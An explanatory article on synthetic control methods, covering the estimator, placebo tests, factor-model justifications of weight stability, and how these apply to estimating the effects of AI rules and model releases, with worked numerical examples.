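# Synthetic control estimates of AI policy effects: can a fit made before a rule or model release be trusted afterwards?

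## How does a synthetic control estimate the effect of one policy?

Synthetic control is a statistical method for estimating how a policy or event affected one large unit, such as a country, a state or a company, when an experiment isn't possible. The analyst finds a weighted average of unaffected units that tracks the real unit before the policy, then estimates the effect from how far the two differ afterwards. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003) introduced the method in *The Economic Costs of Conflict* to estimate what terrorism had cost the economy of the Basque Country, in northern Spain. According to *Synthetic Control Misconceptions* (Pickett, Hill and Cowan, 2026), researchers had used it more than 5,000 times by December 2025. They have applied it to gun laws, minimum wages and immigration, and more recently to laws on artificial intelligence and the release of ChatGPT.

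### The missing comparison

Large policies tend to take effect once, in one place. The country, company, platform or category whose policy effect the analyst wants to know is called the treated unit. The effect in any period is the treated unit's recorded outcome minus its untreated outcome, which is the outcome it would have had in that period without the policy. Nobody can observe the untreated outcome once the policy has started, so the analyst has to estimate it.

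The simplest estimate compares the treated unit with its own past. That works if nothing else affecting the outcome changed at the same time, but usually something did. Cigarette sales in California had been falling for about a decade when the state's tobacco-control programme took effect in 1989, so a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the programme a decline that was already under way. In the Basque Country, the worst years of violence coincided with a slump across Spain. Projecting the old trend forward helps a little, mostly when the effect is large and quick. Over several years, other shocks also affect the outcome, and a single series can't be used to separate their effects from the policy's.

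A single neighbour is rarely similar enough to serve as the comparison, even if it went through the same slump. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, gives the example of West Germany before reunification in 1990. Of 16 other industrialised countries, Austria resembled it most, yet Austria's output per person was about 14,800 dollars against West Germany's 15,800, and its trade openness was 74.6 against 56.8. A blend of Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands came much closer, at 15,802 dollars and 56.9. McClelland and Gault (2017), in *The Synthetic Control Method as a Tool to Understand State Policy*, also point out that geographic closeness is a poor guide to similarity. A policy may also affect the neighbour across the border, which would make the neighbour a poor measure of what would have happened without the policy.

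Then there is the matter of who picks the neighbours. In 1980 about 125,000 Cubans left the port of Mariel for the United States, most of them for Miami, and the economist David Card studied what this did to wages and jobs there by comparing Miami with Atlanta, Los Angeles, Houston and Tampa-St. Petersburg. Cunningham's textbook chapter *Synthetic Control* notes that Card justified the choice of these four cities in a footnote, on the ground that they looked similar. Another four might have given another answer. (A later study using synthetic control reached much the same conclusion as Card, but nobody could have known that from the footnote.)

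### The estimator

A synthetic control replaces the hand-picked neighbours with a weighted average of comparison units, called donors. The analyst first assembles a donor pool of units that the policy is assumed not to have affected, then calculates their weights using only data from before the policy.

Write $Y_{1t}$ for the treated unit's outcome in period $t$, $Y_{jt}$ for the outcome of donor $j$, and $T_0$ for the last period before the policy. In its plainest form the calculation finds the weights $w_j$ that minimise the squared error over the earlier periods:

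$$\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_{j} w_j Y_{jt}\Big)^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

The analyst then freezes the weights and applies them to the donors' later outcomes to get a synthetic outcome. The estimated effect, called the gap, is the treated unit's recorded outcome minus this synthetic one. This estimate relies on weight stability, the assumption that the same weights would still have reproduced the treated unit's outcome in the later period without the policy.

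A small example shows the arithmetic. There are two donors, three periods before the policy and one after it.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 (after the policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated unit | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Donor B | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| Synthetic control (0.75 × A + 0.25 × B) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |

Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 fit the first three periods exactly. In period 1, for example, 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 16 = 10. In period 4, the same weights give 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 22 = 16. The treated unit's actual value was 13, so the estimated effect is −3. A before-and-after comparison would give only −1, the change from 14 to 13. Comparing the treated unit with donor A, the closer donor, in period 4 also gives −1, but this does not account for A having been 2 below the treated unit in the earlier periods.

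Applications usually match on more than past outcomes. The Basque study matched on investment, schooling, population density and the mix of industries, as well as on income. Matching on several predictors requires a second set of weights, which determine how much a mismatch on each one counts. The standard packages for the statistical programs R and Stata set these weights differently by default, so two analysts with the same data and the same donors can publish different gaps without either having made a mistake. Pickett and colleagues compared the defaults on simulated data modelled on Alaska, where they knew the true effect. Wherever the two clearly differed, Stata's default had the larger error.

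### What the limits on the weights prevent

Together, the two conditions on the weights keep the synthetic control within the range of the donors. Suppose the treated unit in the example had recorded 22, 24 and 26 before the policy, higher than either donor in every period. If negative weights were allowed, −0.75 on A and 1.75 on B would fit it perfectly. This would look as good as the fit in the table, but neither donor resembles the treated unit, and the estimate would depend on extrapolating well beyond the data. Under the two conditions, the best option is to put all the weight on B, which misses by 6 in every period, so the failure is easy to see. Abadie and Gardeazabal said they imposed the conditions to prevent such extrapolation. Ordinary regression can give negative weights. When Abadie calculated the country weights implied by a regression estimate for West Germany, four were negative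 (Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain).

The rule that weights sum to one stops the analyst from scaling the donors up or down. Weights of 0.375 and 0.125 would reproduce a treated unit with values of 5, 6 and 7, half those of the treated unit in the table, but the rule excludes these weights because they sum to 0.5. The rule makes sense only when the units' outcomes do not differ because of size. *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods* (Doudchenko and Imbens, 2016) illustrates this with California. No average of smaller states will match the total number of cigarettes Californians smoke, but cigarettes per person is a reasonable target.

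Under these limits, a unit with the highest or lowest outcome of all has no good synthetic control. Doudchenko and Imbens argue that analysts should justify each restriction in each application and not impose it by habit. They add that negative weights may well improve prediction, which seems right, but the limits make the synthetic control easier to scrutinize. Most donors typically end up with a weight of zero, so a reader who knows the countries or companies involved can look at the three or four that remain and object to them.

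Difference-in-differences, an older method, subtracts the comparison group's change from the treated unit's change. The estimate is right if the two would otherwise have moved in parallel, even if their levels differ. In the example it also gives −3, since every series was rising by 2 a period. The two methods give different estimates when donors follow different trends, because synthetic control can weight the donors to match the treated unit's past path instead of taking a plain average.

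### The Basque Country and California

The separatist group ETA killed its first victim in 1968 and began large-scale attacks in the mid-1970s. The Basque Country ranked third among Spain's 17 regions in output per person at the start of the 1970s and sixth by the late 1990s. The rest of Spain was a bad comparison because it was poorer, less densely populated and much less industrial. Abadie and Gardeazabal put the other 16 regions in the donor pool, and the calculation gave Catalonia a weight of 0.85, Madrid 0.15 and the others zero. In the 1960s this synthetic Basque Country had an output per person of 5,271 dollars, against 5,285 for the real one and 3,633 for Spain as a whole. Output per person in the real and synthetic regions stayed close until 1975. Then the real region fell behind, by about 10 percent over the 1980s and 1990s and by as much as 12 percent at one point.

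The synthetic region still had too little industry. Industry made up 45 percent of Basque production before the violence but only 38 percent of the synthetic region's, because no Spanish region was more industrial than the Basque Country and no average of the others could match its share. Heavy industry struggled everywhere in the 1970s, so the later gap in GDP per person might partly reflect factory closures. Abadie and Gardeazabal answered that industry's share later shrank by similar amounts in both (17 and 15 percentage points), and that the GDP gap tended to widen after spikes in killings, which industrial decline would not explain. This is a decent answer, but it relies on the timing of the attacks rather than the fit.

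Seven years later, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) published the study that made the method popular, *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*. It estimated the effect of Proposition 99, which Californians passed in 1988 to raise the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and pay for anti-smoking campaigns. They had 19 years of cigarette sales figures from before the change. From the donor pool, they removed four states that started their own tobacco programmes and seven that raised cigarette taxes steeply, because including these states would have lowered synthetic California's cigarette sales and hidden part of the effect. They also left out the District of Columbia. Of the 38 remaining states, five received weight: Utah (0.334), Nevada (0.234), Montana (0.199), Colorado (0.164) and Connecticut (0.069).

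Utah had the largest weight in the synthetic California, which few people would have guessed. But in 1988 the synthetic state sold 91.6 packs per person and the real one 90.1, while the 38 donors averaged 114.2. After the programme began, sales in the real California fell below those in the synthetic one. The gap averaged almost 20 packs per person a year over 1989–2000, a reduction of roughly a quarter, and reached about 26 packs by 2000.

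The gap for 2000, the figure people usually quote, mixes the effects of two policies. McClelland and Gault point out that California raised its cigarette tax by another 50 cents in 1999, under a different ballot measure. The distortion looks small, since Abadie and colleagues already put the gap at 24 packs in 1997. Still, the method counts any gap that opens after the start date as an effect of the first policy, even if a second policy caused part of it.

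### The placebo test across donors

A synthetic control will drift away from its target to some extent even when nothing has happened, so part of the 26-pack gap may be drift. To judge whether the Basque gap was more than drift, Abadie and Gardeazabal ran the same analysis on Catalonia, which had no comparable terrorism. Synthetic Catalonia tracked the real one until the late 1980s. In 1990–97 the real one ran about 4 percent ahead, which they attributed to investment for the 1992 Barcelona Olympics. The test supported the method but cast a little doubt on the Basque result, because Catalonia made up 85 percent of the synthetic Basque Country. An Olympic boom there would have widened the Basque gap of the 1990s regardless of ETA's terrorism.

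Abadie and colleagues turned this single check into a test. The analyst pretends that each donor in turn had adopted the policy, moves the real treated unit into the donor pool, fits new weights and records the resulting gap. This is the placebo test across donors (another version keeps the treated unit and changes the policy date). Raw gaps are hard to compare because some donors fit poorly even before the policy. New Hampshire sold more cigarettes per person than any other state in the pool in every year before 1989, so no weighted average of the others could match it. Its mean squared error before the policy was 3,437, against about 3 for California. Analysts therefore usually divide each unit's mean squared error after the policy by its mean squared error before. A high ratio means that the fit became much worse after the policy.

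In the running example, the treated unit's squared error is 0 before the policy and 9 after, so its ratio of after to before is infinite. Real data do not fit this exactly. Donor A's closest match is the treated unit, which is off by 2 in each period before the policy and by 1 afterwards, so its ratio is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Donor B is off by 6 before and 9 after, for a ratio of 81 ÷ 36 = 2.25. The treated unit therefore has the highest ratio of the three.

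The p-value is the share of all units, the treated one included, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's:

$$p=\frac{\text{number of units with a ratio at least as large as the treated unit's}}{\text{number of units}}.$$

The count always includes the treated unit, so the numerator is at least 1 and the smallest possible p-value is 1 divided by the number of units, or 1/3 in the example. The p-value would still have been 1/3 if the policy had reduced the treated unit's outcome to zero.

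California's ratio was about 130, higher than that of any of the 38 donors, which gives a p-value of 1/39, or 0.026. If one donor state had ranked above California, the p-value would have been 2/39, or 0.051, just over the conventional 5 percent threshold. The Basque study could not have reached that threshold, because with 17 regions the smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or 0.059. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, show that the test has no power at the 5 percent level with so few units. Significance at that level requires at least 20 units, the treated one and 19 donors. For a rule that binds one AI company with four comparable rivals, the smallest possible p-value is 0.2. Lei and Sudijono propose a refinement that leaves out two units at a time, which yields many more comparisons and a finer scale of p-values. For California it gives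 0.024, close to the original 0.026.

A p-value of 0.026 is a true probability only if all 39 states were equally likely to adopt the policy. They weren't, since California's voters chose it. Abadie and colleagues accept this and interpret the test more weakly, as showing whether the treated unit's gap is unusual compared with the gaps of units without the policy. Even this interpretation is hard to apply to some events, such as German reunification, because it is unclear what a placebo reunification would mean for France. Lei and Sudijono tested how much the assumption matters for California by letting each state's chance of adopting the policy differ from 1/39 by some factor, up or down. At a factor of around 1.4, the result could lose its significance at the 5 percent level. They consider the result robust to moderate departures from equal chances, but 1.4 seems a small margin for the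 state that led the country on tobacco control.

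## Why should a fit made before the policy hold afterwards?

The study fits synthetic California's weights to data up to 1988 but uses them for every year up to 2000. Gunsilius (2022), in *Distributional synthetic controls*, calls this an extrapolation over time. The placebo test can't justify the extrapolation, because any change specific to California would have made the state's gap unusual, whether or not the tobacco programme caused that change.

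Nazaret, Shi and Blei (2023), in *On the Misspecification of Linear Assumptions in Synthetic Control*, treat the fit before the policy and weight stability as separate conditions. Readers can check the fit on a chart, but they need an argument for why the same weights should still hold after the policy.

### The factor model

The original argument starts from a model of where untreated outcomes come from. Abadie and colleagues supposed that a few changing influences, called factors, act on all units at once, and that units differ in how strongly they respond. A recession is a factor in this sense. A region full of steelworks responds to it more than a region full of government offices, and the strength of a region's response is its loading. With one factor, the model is

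$$Y^N_{jt}=\delta_t+\lambda_t\,\mu_j+\varepsilon_{jt}.$$

Here $Y^N_{jt}$ is the untreated outcome of unit $j$ in period $t$, $\delta_t$ is a movement that all units share equally, $\lambda_t$ is the value of the factor, $\mu_j$ is the unit's loading and $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is noise. With several factors there is one $\lambda_t\mu_j$ term for each. (The full version also includes observed characteristics such as income.)

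The subscripts carry the important assumption. The factor has a $t$, so it can move however it likes, but the loading has only a $j$, so it never changes. Abadie equates structural stability in this model with constant loadings, and weight stability follows from it. Because the weights sum to one, $\delta_t$ cancels when we subtract the synthetic control from the treated unit's untreated outcome:

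$$Y^N_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY^N_{jt}=\lambda_t\Big(\mu_1-\sum_j w_j\mu_j\Big)+\text{noise}.$$

If the weighted average of the donors' loadings equals the treated unit's loading, the bracket is zero and only noise is left, whatever the factor does after the policy.

The running example fits this model if the shared movement is 8, 10, 12 and 14 over the four periods, the factor equals 1 throughout, and the loadings are 0 for donor A, 8 for donor B and 2 for the treated unit. The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 match the loadings, since 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the factor had doubled in period 4, donor A's outcome would still have been 14, donor B's would have been 30, and the treated unit's untreated outcome would have been 18. The old weights still give the correct answer, since 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 30 = 18. Difference-in-differences with a plain average of the two donors would have predicted 20, because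 it adds the donors' average rise of 6 to the treated unit's period 3 outcome of 14. Abadie and colleagues point out that this older method corresponds to the special case in which the factors never change.

### From matched outcomes to matched loadings

Nobody observes the loadings, so an analyst can't match them directly. The 2010 paper proposed matching a long run of outcomes and inferring that the loadings match too.

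Suppose there is no noise and only one factor. A perfect fit then means that the factor times the mismatch in loadings was zero in every period before the policy, so if the factor was ever nonzero in those periods, the mismatch must be zero. With two factors, the fit can be perfect despite a mismatch. If both factors always had the same value before the policy, a mismatch of +1 on one and −1 on the other would cancel in every period. Abadie and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the factors moved in sufficiently different ways before the policy. The matrix of the factors' squares and cross-products must be nonsingular, so that an analyst who knew the factors could solve for the loadings.

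Noise makes the inference less secure, because the calculation picks weights that suit the noise as well as the factors. Abadie and colleagues put a ceiling on the resulting bias. In the simplest version of their result,

$$|\text{bias}|\;\le\;\frac{\bar\lambda^2F}{\xi}\;\bar\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{J}{T_0}}.$$

$F$ is the number of factors, and $\bar\lambda$ is an upper bound on the size of any factor, before or after the policy. $\xi$ measures how far the factors moved separately before the policy, and is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of their average matrix of squares and cross-products. $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the noisiest donor, $J$ is the number of donors, and $T_0$ is the number of periods before the policy. Noisier outcomes and more donors raise the ceiling, while quadrupling the number of pre-policy periods halves it.

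This guarantee is weaker than people sometimes assume. It requires an exact fit, and Abadie warns that a long series can't reduce the bias if the fit is bad. The ceiling on the bias can also be high. California had 38 donors and 19 years of data, so the square root is about 1.4, and the fraction in front can't be less than 1. The ceiling in this version is therefore at least 1.4 times the noise in the noisiest state, though versions that use higher moments of the noise can be somewhat tighter. Most importantly for weight stability, the proof shows that noise matters less as the series gets longer, but it assumes constant loadings without justifying that assumption.

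### Large units made of small ones

In *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods*, Shi, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) explain why cigarette sales should follow a factor model by starting from the people in each state rather than the state as a whole.

Suppose there are two types of people. Without the policy, the first type would average 8, 10, 12 and 14 over the four periods, and the second type 16, 18, 20 and 22. Everyone in donor A belongs to the first type and everyone in donor B to the second, while the treated unit is three-quarters first type and one-quarter second. The averages are then exactly those in the running example, and the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are just the treated unit's population shares. In general,

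$$E\big[Y^N_{jt}\big]=\sum_s E_t\big[Y^N\mid s\big]\,P_j(s),$$

where $E_t[Y^N\mid s]$ is the average untreated outcome of people of type $s$ in period $t$, and $P_j(s)$ is the share of unit $j$'s population that belongs to that type. This is a factor model, with the types' average outcomes as the factors and the population shares as the loadings. It is linear because averages are linear, even when the behaviour of individuals isn't. In simulations with nonlinear individual behaviour, Shi and colleagues found that synthetic control could predict a group's mean but failed to predict its median.

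The derivation needs four conditions. First, people of the same type must behave alike wherever they live. Second, the mix of types in each unit must stay the same before and after the policy. Other causes of behaviour may change, as long as they change in the same way everywhere for people of a given type. Third, there must be at least as many donors as types that distinguish the treated unit from the donors. Fourth, each of those types must be present in at least one donor.

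Of these conditions, the one on the mix looks the easiest to break. Suppose people move for reasons unrelated to the policy, and by period 4 the treated unit is half one type and half the other. Its untreated outcome is now 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 22 = 18, but the old weights still give 16. The analyst therefore reports an effect of −3 when the true effect is −5.

The conditions are strict, but people can use evidence to debate whether they hold, whereas loadings can't be observed. For example, a demographer can say whether California's population changed relative to Utah's in the 1990s. The conditions also allow a wider choice of donors, because a donor only has to be a group of people and needn't be the same kind of unit as the treated one. Shi and colleagues built a close match for California from the US Census Bureau's regional divisions instead of individual states.

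The requirement for enough similar donors is harder to check. Shi and colleagues simulated five donors over 20 periods and increased the number of types that set the treated unit apart from them. Once there were more than five such types, the error in later, held-out periods rose much faster than the error in the periods used for fitting, so the problem was hard to see from the fit. Nazaret and colleagues later pointed out that the derivation also requires a finite list of distinct types. If people differ along a continuous scale, even infinitely many donors may not reproduce the treated unit's mix exactly.

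### Mechanisms that stay the same

The condition on the mix of types assumes that the mix is the same before and after the policy. Zeitler, Vlontzos and Gilligan-Lee (2023), in *Non-parametric identifiability and sensitivity analysis of synthetic control models*, objected that every earlier proof had made a similar assumption, usually without saying so. The proofs required their conditions to hold in all periods, although analysts can learn the weights only from the periods before the policy. Zeitler and colleagues tried to derive stability from a more basic principle.

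Zeitler and colleagues use the example of an advertising campaign in one region. Sales there depend on causes that the analyst doesn't observe, such as residents' incomes and ages. The same causes affect sales in regions without the campaign, called donors, so donor sales can serve as proxies for them. They assume that any variation in the hidden causes shows up in donor sales, and that the functions turning these causes into sales are the same in every period. They then prove that a single function of donor sales gives, in every period, the sales expected in the campaign region had there been no campaign. Ordinary synthetic control is the case in which this function is a weighted sum.

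The fit can still hold if the causes themselves change. For example, a recession after the policy does not undermine it, provided that the recession also affects the donors and each region's sales respond to it as they would have before.

It seems to me an improvement in where the assumption sits, though the assumption hasn't gone away.

The assumption that a mechanism works the same way in every period also covers the period after the policy, and Zeitler and colleagues say that nobody can test their assumptions on data. They also show that the estimate is biased if a hidden cause affects the treated unit, has no proxy among the donors, and changes its distribution after the policy. While its distribution stays the same, the cause does no harm, because the fitted function already includes its average effect. In one of their simulations, such a cause raises the outcome by 0.5 whenever it is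 present. It is present half the time before the policy and all the time afterwards, so the estimate is off by 0.25.

### Unique weights that do not shift

Koo and Guo (2026), in *Synthetic Control with Weight Uncertainty*, state conditions the weights must meet, without addressing where the weights come from. The first is that only one set of weights gives the best fit before the policy. The second is weight stability.

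The first condition fails when donors move together. Add a donor C to the running example that recorded 8, 10 and 12 before the policy, exactly like donor A, and then 18 in period 4. The weight of 0.75 can now go to A, to C or to any split between them, and the fit is perfect every time. With all of it on A, the synthetic control is 16 in period 4 and the gap is −3. With all of it on C, the synthetic control is 19 and the gap is −6. Nothing in the first three periods favours one answer over the other. (If A and C had stayed together in period 4, the choice wouldn't have mattered.)

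Real donors often come close to this. In the Basque study, most correlations between the selected regions and the rest of the donor pool were near one. When Koo and Guo slightly changed the pre-conflict data, the calculation selected substantially different regions.

The second condition can fail even if the relationship between the treated unit and the donors stays the same. Koo and Guo point out that a change in the donors alone can shift the best linear weights, because those weights depend on the range of values the donors take. Suppose the treated unit's untreated outcome always equals the larger of the outcomes of two donors, A and B. While B's outcome is larger, putting all the weight on B fits perfectly. If B's outcome then falls to 12 while A's rises to 14, the untreated outcome is 14 but the old weights predict 12, and all the weight should now be on A.

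That example is extreme, but the same thing happens to a smaller degree whenever an analyst uses a weighted sum to approximate a curved relationship and the donors then move to a different part of the curve. If the relationship is linear, a change in the donors doesn't cause this problem. So showing that nothing about the treated unit has changed isn't enough to show that the weights are stable. It also matters whether the donors have moved outside their earlier range, and whether the weighted sum was only a local approximation.

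### A factor that appears after the policy

The estimated effect in the running example was −3. Suppose instead that the policy did nothing, but a new factor with a value of −3 appeared in period 4 and affected only the treated unit. That unit's outcome without the policy would then be 16 − 3 = 13, the same as its observed outcome, so the new factor would explain the whole gap.

To get the general formula, write $f_t$ for the value of the new factor and $\phi_j$ for unit $j$'s loading on it. If the weights match the loadings on all the older factors, then apart from noise

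$$\text{estimated effect}-\text{true effect}=f_t\Big(\phi_1-\sum_j w_j\phi_j\Big).$$

The bias is the size of the factor times the mismatch in loadings. In the example, the treated unit has a loading of 1 and both donors have 0, so the bias is −3 × 1 = −3. If donor A also had a loading of 1, its outcome would have been 11 instead of 14. The synthetic control would have fallen to 13.75, reducing the bias to −0.75. If both donors had a loading of 1, there would have been no bias. A new shock of any size causes no bias if it affects the treated unit and its synthetic control equally.

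Data from before the policy can't reveal the mismatch. The new factor was zero in periods 1 to 3, so the treated unit would have recorded 10, 12 and 14 whether its loading on that factor was 0, 1 or 100. The analyst would have found the same weights and the same perfect fit in each case. Thirty more years of earlier data would not have helped if the factor had been zero in those years too. The 2010 bound doesn't limit the bias either, because a factor that stayed at zero before the policy makes $\xi$ zero, which makes the bound infinite.

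A factor that was already present before the policy can also cause this trouble. *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) studies "silent factors", which varied before the policy but moved so closely with other factors that the data can hardly separate them. Its main example is Iran, which faced a European Union oil embargo in 2012, the same year its banks lost access to SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payment messages. Two years later, the world oil price fell by more than half. During the 2000s, oil prices and incomes in most emerging economies had risen together, so a country with rapid underlying growth looked much like a country with a lot of oil.

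Oil income averaged 23 percent of Iran's GDP before the sanctions, and no donor had more than 17 percent. Synthetic Iran was 15.5 percentage points less dependent on oil than the real country, yet it tracked Iran's income per person before 2012 with a typical error of about 1.4 percent. The standard estimate was a 12 percent loss of output per person in 2012–15 and a lasting loss of 8 percent after that. When Spruk adjusted for dependence on oil, the 12 percent loss remained but the lasting loss disappeared. Spruk concludes only that these donors can't be used to measure the long-run effect, not that there was none. Spruk could adjust for oil because oil prices and oil dependence are both on record, but an analyst who doesn't know what the new factor is can't make the same adjustment.

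The break can also come from the donors. Ding and Toulis (2020), in *Dynamical Systems Theory for Causal Inference with Application to Synthetic Control Methods*, showed this using the California study. They added nine unemployment series to the donor pool, after altering them to resemble cigarette sales up to 1989 and then drop by 90. The calculation gave one of these series a weight of 0.3, more than any real state received. At that weight, the drop of 90 lowered synthetic California by 27 packs, which changed the estimated effect from a reduction of 19 packs to an increase of 8. A sensible analyst would exclude unemployment figures as donors for cigarette sales, but would do so from knowledge of the subject, because the fit did not rule them out.

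### Why studies assume stability, and how a fit can be luck

Most applied studies assume weight stability with little defense. Ding and Toulis and Zeitler and colleagues both call it an implicit assumption. Studies mainly leave it untested because a direct test would require the untreated outcome after the policy, which cannot be observed. They instead present the fit before the policy and rely on the 2010 argument that a long, close match implies matched loadings. Pickett and colleagues note that support for the method comes mainly from proofs that assume a particular process behind the data, and that surprisingly few tests examine how it performs on short series when the process is unknown.

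The assumption is often reasonable. The mix of people in an American state changes slowly, and so do smoking habits, so weights fitted to data from the 1980s were probably still about right in the early 1990s. The weights become harder to justify as the estimate gets further from the data used to fit them.

Even if the loadings never change, a close fit may be luck. Suppose that all units start at the same level and each unit's outcome goes up or down by one at random in each period, so no donor has any real connection to the treated unit. After four periods, there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of 38 donors has followed exactly the same path as the treated unit, but that donor is no better a guide to the fifth period than the others. After 19 periods, the chance of such a match is about 1 in 14,000. Weighted averages make chance matches easier because they can combine donors whose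 errors happen to cancel.

A synthetic control overfits when it has the wrong loadings but still matches the treated unit before the policy. Abadie explains that this can happen only if the noise happens to offset the mismatch, which is unlikely over a long series with little noise. It is much more likely when the series is short, the outcome is noisy or the donor pool is large. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) also notes that synthetic control doesn't exactly reconstruct the loadings in finite samples. Estimating the loadings directly doesn't solve the problem, because short series only weakly identify the treated unit's loadings, according to *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026).

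Improving the fit can make the estimate worse. Shi and colleagues tried adding variables to the matching in simulations with 15 periods and five donors. The badly chosen variables were group averages of individual characteristics, which need not be linearly related to the outcome. Adding them lowered the average squared error from 0.07 to 0.06 in the fitting periods but raised it from 0.14 to 0.24 in the later periods.

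Abadie advises keeping unsuitable units out of the donor pool, filtering out noise where possible, including strong predictors of the outcome and collecting data for as long a period as possible before the policy. A longer series makes a chance fit less likely, but it also includes earlier years, when the loadings may have been different. Abadie suggests giving more weight to the most recent data, which helps with old structural breaks but not with one that occurs at the same time as the policy.

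## Which changes to an AI system break the assumption, and which are the effect being measured?

When a rule on AI takes effect, many things can change at once. A company may retrain its model, withdraw a feature, block some of its users or start counting incidents differently, and other users may leave on their own. Some of these changes make weights fitted to the old system useless, but a new model built to comply with the rule doesn't make them wrong.

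### Changes to the treated system

Weight stability is an assumption about the untreated outcome. In a footnote, Abadie notes that the method needs no assumptions about how the treated unit's outcome arises under the policy, because that outcome is observed. The effect can also be any size in any period.

Suppose a rule requires a company to reduce dangerous medical advice from its chatbot, and the company responds by replacing the underlying model with a very different one. Harm from the new chatbot may no longer move with harm from rival products, but that doesn't break the method. If it did, the method would work only for policies that changed very little. The synthetic control only has to predict how much harm there would have been without the rule, when the company would not have replaced the model. The effect is the difference between that amount and the harm that actually occurred.

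The untreated outcome includes the new models the company would have released without the rule, because AI companies update their models often. The donors therefore have to track the effects of releases that never happened. This is harder than what Utah and Nevada had to track in the tobacco study, because smoking habits change slowly. Suppose the company would have made a safety upgrade in the same month even without the rule, and no donor made a similar one. The weighted donors then no longer estimate the untreated outcome correctly. If the company makes the same upgrade because of the rule, the upgrade is part of the effect. The code may be identical in both cases, so the analyst has to find out what the company would have done without the rule.

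The same distinction applies to a system's users. In the earlier example from Shi and colleagues' model, the treated unit's mix of people changed for reasons unrelated to the policy, and the estimate was off by 2. If the rule itself drives people away, the outcome without the rule would still reflect the old mix, and the old weights still predict it.

### How a policy could alter the weights

Koo and Guo seem to disagree. They remark that the treatment itself can alter the relationship between the treated unit and the donors, which would shift the weights. But their model for the periods after the policy is, in the notation used here,

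$$Y^N_{1t}=\sum_j w_j^{\text{after}}\,Y^N_{jt}+\text{noise}.$$

The left side is the treated unit's outcome without the policy. The right side contains the donors' outcomes without the policy, which Koo and Guo assume equal their recorded outcomes. Because both sides are defined without the policy, it can't change the weights directly, however much it changes the treated unit.

The remark makes sense if the policy affects something other than the treated unit's later outcome. The policy may change the donors' outcomes, so they no longer show what would have happened to the donors without it. Companies may respond before the official date, so the analyst fits the weights to behaviour the policy has already changed. Or the policy may change which incidents people record.

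A policy can also coincide with a shift it didn't cause, because whatever prompted the policy affected the outcome too. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) describes a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut that followed a record year for traffic deaths. Deaths fell from 324 in 1955 to 284 in 1956, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell thought the crackdown had done some good, but that part of the fall would have happened anyway, because a more ordinary year usually follows an extreme one.

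An AI rule that follows a burst of incidents at one company raises the same problem. If the burst was temporary, fitting the weights to it makes the synthetic control too high afterwards, so the company's return to normal looks like an effect of the rule. The problem is worse with a short series because the burst has more influence on the weights.

### What the gap contains

To separate these possibilities, let $Y_{jt}$ now stand for the harm that actually occurred, counted the same way as before the policy, and let $r_{jt}$ be the recorded figure minus that harm. We also need a slightly wider definition of the untreated outcome $Y^N_{jt}$, which Sakaguchi and Tagawa (2024), in *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, define as the outcome if no unit received the policy. Donors therefore have untreated outcomes too, and any difference between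 a donor's actual and untreated outcomes is a spillover.

Writing each recorded figure in the gap as $Y_{jt}+r_{jt}$, then adding and subtracting the untreated outcomes, gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gap}_t={}&\underbrace{Y_{1t}-Y^N_{1t}}_{\text{effect on the treated unit}}
+\underbrace{Y^N_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY^N_{jt}}_{\text{shocks the weighted donors did not share}}\\
&-\underbrace{\sum_j w_j\big(Y_{jt}-Y^N_{jt}\big)}_{\text{weighted spillover}}
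+\underbrace{r_{1t}-\sum_j w_jr_{jt}}_{\text{difference in recording}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any weights and any data. The synthetic control estimate is right when the last three terms add up to zero.

Weight stability concerns only the second term, which contains the previously derived bias from new factors, ordinary noise, and any error in the fitted weights.

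Spillover, the policy's effect on the donors, can bias the estimate even when the weights are exactly right. *The inclusive synthetic control method* (Di Stefano and Mellace, 2024) separates this bias from the error that arises when the donors fail to reproduce the untreated outcome. The spillover bias depends only on the affected donors' weights and on how much the policy changed their outcomes, so a better fit before the policy reduces the bias only if it moves weight away from those donors.

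The recording term is an old concern in policy evaluation. Campbell called it "instrumentation", meaning a change in the measuring instrument, the observers or the scores. The term cancels if every unit's records change by the same amount, but not if a rule redefines a reportable incident for only one company.

### Four explanations for one graph

In the running example, the treated unit's outcome after the policy is 13, and the synthetic control's is 16. At least four different histories would produce this gap of −3.

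| What happened | Effect on treated unit | Unshared shock | Weighted spillover (subtracted) | Recording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule cut harm by 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| An unrelated event cut harm by 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| The rule cut harm by 2 and moved 1 to each donor | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Harm stayed at 16, but 3 cases ceased to be reportable | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

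If the rule moved harm to the donors, the 14 and 22 they recorded would have been 13 and 21 without it. The right comparison is then 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 21 = 15, so the true effect is 13 − 15 = −2. The synthetic control is too high by 1 because the rule raised the donors' figures.

All four cases produce the same graph, with the same perfect fit over the first three periods. The terms can also cancel. If the rule cut harm by 3 but led the company to record 3 cases it would previously have missed, the gap would be zero and the rule would appear to have had no effect.

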